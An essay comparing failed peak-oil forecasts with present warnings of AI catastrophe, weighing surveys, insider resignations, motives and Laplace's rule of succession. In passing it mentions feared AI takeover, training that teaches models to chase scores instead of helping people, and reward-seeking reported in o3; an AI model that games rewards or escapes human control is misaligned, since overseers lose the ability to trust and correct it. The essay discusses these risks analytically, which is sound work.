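Opinion among AI researchers may have shifted since 2023, when 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the size of any change is uncertain.

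Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert estimates from May and June 2026 of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations about the pace of progress.

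AI models also give estimates of the risk, but their agreement adds little evidence because they are probably repeating published opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first of Grace's questions to 241 models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

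### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a former colleague, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (McGreevy, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, 2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who says the chance is close to zero.

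In November, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano had told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped to invent the method of training models on human approval, and he fears that training teaches models to score well instead of helping people. Unlike most warnings of extinction, his covers a period short enough to test. But he gave no number, and "high" could mean 20%, so he would not necessarily be wrong if no takeover has happened by the end of 2029.

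The same month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that it came out on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, by the organisers' count. They included Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against AI risk, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The signatures therefore show widespread distrust of one company, but they can't be counted as support for the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe.

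The wider public is more worried about AI than it ever was about peak oil. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 poll in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar result after the September warnings. In the 2025 poll, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots helpful. Peak oil had a small following and AI fears have a large one, but the size of a following is little evidence of whether the feared event will happen.

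### Forecasts or plans

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people give AI forecasters too much credit. In *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), he argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and investors, and that the companies then receive trillions of dollars to make the scenarios come true. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes. He compares them with the computer models of the 1970s that predicted overpopulation and collapse, and complains that charts and numbers make a political choice look like a technical one.

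His argument is a good reason not to be too impressed by accurate forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a group of forecasters, most of them pessimistic about the outcome, were about right on tests of AI research. If they had been reading the companies' plans, their success shows that the plans worked and is weaker evidence of their insight.

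But a plan is also evidence about the future. Someone who predicts that a bridge will open next year because the builders have the money and the steel is making a good forecast. Recht says that engineers with enough resources can bend reality to their will, which is a reason to expect the companies to succeed. Money does not guarantee success, as self-driving cars show. Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis by 2020 and did not deliver them. Still, vast spending on capable AI makes forecasts of it more likely to come true.

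The catastrophe part is different, because no company is trying to have its own systems take over. Recht says the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, whether it kills people or keeps them as pets. But OpenAI's leaders say they want people to stay in control, and even if they are insincere, losing control would ruin them too. So the scenarios combine a plan to build powerful AI with a prediction that it will go wrong. Spending makes powerful AI more likely, and raises the risk of it going wrong mainly by leaving less time for safety work.

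Nobody was trying to make world oil output peak, and forecasters like Campbell could not have caused a peak by writing about it. If investors had believed him, they would have paid more for oil and drilled more wells, which would have delayed the peak. AI warnings, however, may have sped up the development they warned about. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, because his writing had interested many people in it and helped to inspire OpenAI. But people can also cancel plans to build AI, whereas no vote could have increased the amount of conventional oil in the ground.

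### Why motive is weak evidence

People on every side of both debates had something to gain. Peak oil writers sold books and gave paid talks, and Simmons's bank did better when companies drilled more. Oil companies had reason to reassure customers and investors that supply was safe. In AI, safety organisations depend on donors who worry about the risk, and a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Those who doubt the risk have interests too. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, left Meta to start a company based on an alternative to language models.

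Suppose you put the chance of a danger at 10% and then hear an expert warn of it. If the expert would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 31%. If the expert profits from warnings and would give one 60% of the time, rather than 20%, when there is no danger, your estimate should rise only to 13%. The motive removes most of the warning's weight, but it doesn't push your estimate below 10%. Likewise, a doubter's profit from reassurance weakens the reassurance but doesn't turn it into evidence of danger.

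Some people have risked their own money to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right, since the man in New Mexico with the bunker and the six horses was also sincere about peak oil.

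You can learn more from a forecaster's refusal to revise than from their motives. If someone would give the same warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the warning should not change your estimate of the danger, however honest they are. Motives are also hard to establish, while anyone can compare what a forecaster said before and after an event. Campbell kept moving his date for the peak without changing his argument, which is a better reason to discount him than anything about his career. That justifies ignoring the person, but the claim might still be true. Hubbert, for example, hardly changed his estimate of American oil in two decades, and he got the date of the peak right.

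Some AI researchers have given up a job or a goal after changing their minds about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he said he no longer believed this, and left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and within a few years decided that doing so could kill everyone.

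Critics say that Yudkowsky, who formed his view before anyone had built a large language model, has revised it too little since. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values should have made Yudkowsky more hopeful. Yudkowsky answered that he had doubted only whether a system would care about those values. His answer is consistent with his argument, but it leaves open which behaviour in a system less capable than people would lower his estimate of the risk.

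The same test applies to people who doubt the warnings. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. LeCun still regards language models as a dead end, and he too should say what result would change his mind.

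## What failed predictions of doom say about new ones

The comparison between peak oil and AI catastrophe dates from at least 2010. That year, a contributor to an online forum about reasoning, where worry about AI was common, noticed similarities between the two camps. Both attracted engineers and people who liked to study cognitive bias, and both extrapolated from a real trend, computing power for AI and Hubbert's curve of oil production for peak oil. But the AI camp expected technology to improve until a machine killed everyone, while the peak oil camp expected the economy to decline until society collapsed.

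The contributor found this odd because the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same assumptions, and know each other's estimates, cannot go on disagreeing. The simplest explanation is that the camps started from different assumptions. Another member pointed out that both camps could be right, in which case people would have to build AI before energy ran short but not so early that it was unsafe.

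After the price of oil fell to about $80 a barrel in 2014, former believers on the forum explained how they had come to believe in peak oil. One had believed that oil from shale would return barely more energy than it took to extract. Another wondered whether the failure of the peak oil prediction should make people mistrust abstract arguments, especially for outcomes they want.

The energy argument was abstract but logically sound. It failed because nobody had measured the number it depended on. That is a reason to distrust unmeasured numbers, and the AI argument also depends on some. Dave Heatley of NZAE suspects that many people overlooked the flaws in peak oil because they liked how it lent urgency to causes they already supported, such as less driving. Few people want AI to kill everyone, although Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*,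 suspects that some who warn of it enjoy the drama.

### MIRI's study of old forecasts

In 2013 MIRI wanted to know whether anyone can usefully plan for events decades away. It asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to examine past attempts, and committed in advance to publishing their emails on the subject.

His most surprising case was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and three colleagues that sold 12 million copies. It used a computer model to explore what would happen if population and industry kept growing. Sinick first took it for another failed prediction like Ehrlich's. The oldest of the four writers was 31, none had a record in long-term forecasting, and they seemed to have forgotten that people find substitutes for scarce materials.

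After reading the book, Sinick reported in his *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* that its main claim was conditional: if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100. The book discussed substitutes at length and argued that even with unlimited resources, growth would produce more and more pollution, and that each further cut in pollution would cost more than the last. Sinick concluded that critics and sympathisers had both misrepresented the book. Many critics, for example, said it had predicted a collapse by 2000.

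*The Limits to Growth* (1972) included a table in which oil would last 20 years if consumption kept growing exponentially and known reserves never increased, or 50 years if reserves were five times as large. A reader who skipped these conditions could easily have expected oil to run out in 1992.

Because of its conditions, the book cannot fairly be called a false prophecy, but the conditions also make its claim hard to test. The claim cannot be proved wrong before 2100, and it does not cover a world where growth slows. The book deserves more credit for care than for foresight, because growth did slow. Oil consumption grew by more than 7% a year in the decade before the book appeared and has grown by little more than 1% a year since 1973.

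Sinick thought it was relevant to AI because it also warned of an unprecedented threat that exponential growth could bring on suddenly. A reader of his notes said the two dangers were competing for the title of worst existential risk, and that people who worried about one tended to be suspicious of people who worried about the other.

The study's other main cases were mixed. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius described how carbon dioxide warms the Earth with an equation that scientists still use. But he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he thought the warming would do good. Hubbert also misjudged human behavior when he assumed that demand for oil would keep rising. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, expected automation to cause a slump far worse than the Great Depression. Sinick thought Wiener had held to one big idea and revised it too little as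 evidence came in.

MIRI drew no confident conclusions from so few cases, and because it works on distant dangers, it has an interest in finding that long-range planning can succeed. Sinick's reversal is still a useful caution about lists of failed predictions, because anyone who compiles one from books' reputations will include books that made no such prediction.

### The sceptics' case

In IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, Vaclav Smil, who writes about energy and its history, treated peak oil as typical of a wider habit of predicting catastrophe. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes fear of AI as one more panic and every earlier panic as mistaken.

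Ben Landau-Taylor gave a fuller version in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He finds that the public had no such fear of technology before the First World War, and that Jevons's worry about coal stayed among intellectuals. After 1918 many people expected the next war to end civilisation, but the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. Since then the public has feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted minerals, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

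In his account, each fear begins when thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then describe it vividly as happening within a decade or two, using looser arguments that they label as scenarios. Activists and journalists drop the labels. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, and nobody announces that the danger has passed. He thinks the error is an unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

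Peak oil fits this well, since believers went from the fact that oil is finite to a date for peak production. Landau-Taylor thinks AI forecasters make the same move, and notes that Cotra admitted her biological anchors assumed a rather unrealistic route to advanced AI. But among forecasts of AI's abilities whose dates have passed, most predicted slower progress than actually occurred, so this criticism of the AI argument is weak. It applies better to the argument's later steps, about AI's aims and permanent loss of control, where people have to rely on judgement instead of measurement. Landau-Taylor himself accepts that weapons have become more destructive and that each new prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits.

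In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller recalls that Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared in 1979 that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Morgenthau's certainty made his error plain. Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade are harder to prove wrong, because if nothing happens they can claim to have been "90 percent right".

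He is correct that one such forecast is nearly impossible to refute. If you give equal weight to someone who puts the risk at 10% a decade and someone who puts it at zero, the first person still deserves 47% of your confidence after one safe decade and 32% after seven. A forecast of higher risk loses credibility faster. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks there is "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life, by death, enslavement or collateral damage. If he repeated that every year for five years and nothing happened, his share of your confidence would drop from half to 25%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% is also hard to refute, and a forecaster who called catastrophe certain, like Morgenthau, would be easier to refute, but that wouldn't make the forecast any better.

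The July 2025 essay *Lessons From Peak Oil* tries to turn the peak oil movement's mistakes into a checklist for judging new warnings. It says the movement underestimated invention, treated resources as fixed, extended trends without allowing for feedback, and underrated people's ability to adapt. It counts AI misalignment among the legitimate risks, but complains that some people assume nobody can solve it.

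The question about invention has two answers for AI. Someone who underestimates progress in safety research will overestimate the danger, while someone who underestimates progress in AI's abilities will think the danger is further away than it is. Feedback is ambiguous too, since a high oil price slows consumption but AI that improves AI would speed up AI development. The checklist works better for shortages, which invention relieves, than for a danger that invention creates.

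### What ten false alarms are worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If an event has happened s times in n trials, its chance next time is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten false alarms and no disaster, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, that the next prediction of disaster will come true. That is higher than Carlsmith's first estimate of 5%, and about twenty times the 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave for extinction by AI. Ten failed predictions are therefore not enough to justify dismissing the next one. This estimate also depends heavily on which predictions are counted.

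| Warnings counted | Number | Came true | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil alone | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Ten famous warnings of civilisation's end | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| A hundred such warnings, famous or not | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Six resource warnings, including cod and the Aral Sea | 6 | 2 | 38% |
| None, because AI has no precedent | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last row shows the rule's weakness. Laplace assumed that, before any evidence, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so his rule gives even odds to a disaster nobody has ever considered. With few cases, the estimate depends mostly on that assumption.

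The first row shows why Alexander loses patience with people who argue from a single example. On Astral Codex Ten he mocked the argument that because people once feared coffee and coffee is safe, AI will be safe too. A long list is better evidence than one case, but it is hard to compile fairly. The fears of nuclear blast, fallout and winter that Landau-Taylor lists could count as one false alarm or three. Nuclear winter arguably should not count at all, because it was predicted to follow a large nuclear war and there has not been one. Global warming is still under way.

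*On AI Doom* raises the question of whether earlier generations had well-reasoned fears of extinction. If most of them feared lesser ruin, or feared extinction without much argument, there are fewer failed predictions to compare with those about AI. IICEC (2020), an energy report from a Turkish university, finds that predictions of resource apocalypse have virtually all failed, while their defenders insist that only the timing was wrong. That record is long, but resource shortages raise prices, and higher prices prompt a correction. A pessimist could choose an opposite reference class, such as encounters between a species and a much more capable one. AI belongs to all of these classes, and no rule determines which one to use.

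Evidence about the particular case then changes the estimate. The calculation is easiest to follow in odds, where a chance of 1 in 12 is 1 to 11. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if a disaster were coming than if it were not.

| Factor from specific evidence | Starting from 1 in 12 | Starting from 1 in 102 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
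| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 21% | 3% |
| 10 | 48% | 9% |
| 50 | 82% | 33% |

Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. To reach that range after ten false alarms, Alexander needs evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by between about 3 and 5.5. After a hundred, the multiplier must be between 25 and 50.

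Suppose someone thinks an attack like the one on Hugging Face was 80% likely if AI is heading for catastrophe and 40% likely if it is not. The attack should then double her odds of catastrophe. If she thinks the reward-seeking in o3 also doubles the odds, the two findings together multiply them by 4 only if the findings are independent. The combined factor is probably lower, since both may come from training that rewards high scores. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat in Vaid's experiments would be evidence against catastrophe. Specific evidence can easily multiply the odds by 3 or 4, but multiplying them by 50 would take much stronger evidence than anyone has yet found.

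Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) cites three by Pinker, from 2019, 2022 and 2023. GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. By Laplace's rule, three misses out of three leave a 20% chance that the next such forecast is right. However, Alexander chose the examples to embarrass an opponent. They also concern what AI can do, so they do not refute Pinker's doubts about a takeover, just as Campbell's wrong dates for peak oil did not refute the claim that oil is finite.

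### Why the record might mislead

A pessimist can answer that the record would contain no human extinctions whether past dangers had a 1% or a 50% chance of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to record one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010.

Philosophers dispute how much we can learn from having survived, given that we could not have observed our own extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, our survival may be evidence that the danger of extinction was low.

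Survivorship bias cannot explain why peak oil did not bring down industrial society, because a collapse short of extinction would have left survivors to observe it. The same is true of most of the old warnings, which were about disasters such as famines, wars and exhausted mines. If ten warnings had each carried an independent 30% chance of a collapse that half of humanity survived, the chance of seeing no collapse would be under 3%.

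Another reply is that some warnings prevent what they predict, as happened with the ozone layer. Landau-Taylor's own account supports this, since he says that industry solved its pollution problem but adds that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements in the 1970s. If two of ten warnings were about real dangers that people averted, the rule gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance that the next warning is about a real danger, and still a 1/12 chance of disaster. The 1/12 figure applies to AI only if people respond to this warning about as well as they did to the others.

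The claim that a disaster didn't happen because people heeded the warning needs evidence each time, since it could otherwise excuse any failed prediction. High oil prices led companies to produce shale oil, and would have done so without Colin Campbell's warnings about peak oil. Indian farmers were already planting better wheat when Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out.

The Y2K bug is a harder case. Programmers feared that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong. Hemenway (2010), in *Apocalypse, Not*, called it the most unnecessary panic of his lifetime, and it made him sceptical of fellow peak oil believers who expected collapse. Defenders say the repairs worked, but Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States and also had few failures,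 which suggests that much of the effort was unnecessary. Some of it may still have been necessary, because those countries used software that American companies had already fixed.

Pessimists also point out that a disaster need happen only once. Under Laplace's assumptions, after ten false alarms the chance that the next ten are all false too is 11/21, or 52%, so someone who dismisses all of the next ten has a 48% chance of being wrong about at least one. The calculation doesn't identify which one, though, and predicting an unlimited loss isn't enough to justify unlimited resources, since anyone who warns of extinction can predict such a loss.

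A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. A precaution that cuts an 8% risk by a quarter is worth up to 2% of the loss. If the risk is 1%, it is worth up to 0.25%. False alarms can also harm people. IICEC mentions governments that adopted population control because of fears about scarcity, and in 1976 India sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. Acting on Arrhenius's optimistic forecast would also have done harm.

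Alexander made the best-known reply in a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He describes a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind and stops checking. The guard is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because he was hired only to catch the rare burglar. Alexander argues that experts who secretly rely on such a rule make things worse. When several of them agree that there is no danger, the public takes their agreement as fresh evidence and becomes more confident than the rule can justify.

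*A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* helps explain why people are sceptical of AI risk. Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people filter them by rules of thumb, and the case for AI risk fails eight useful ones. These rules are reasonable for a busy person deciding what to read, but they don't excuse an expert from checking the claims when that is their job. This is a good reason not to treat "doomsayers are always wrong" as an assessment of AI.

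Alexander's parable can also mislead, because the burglar in it is certain to come eventually and it leaves out how to recognise him. In another of his stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and the queen dismisses the honest experts for their false alarms. Suppose one of these experts raises the alarm in 90% of the years when the volcano will erupt and in 5% of the others. After her alarm, the chance of an eruption that year is about 1 in 57. Nearly all her alarms are false, but each is a good reason to check the mountain, because an eruption is then almost 18 times as likely as in an average year.

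Impatience with new predictions of doom is still natural. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)* (2016) says that repeated alarms have left people "almost numb to warnings, no matter how well-founded". The remedy is for experts to raise fewer false alarms.
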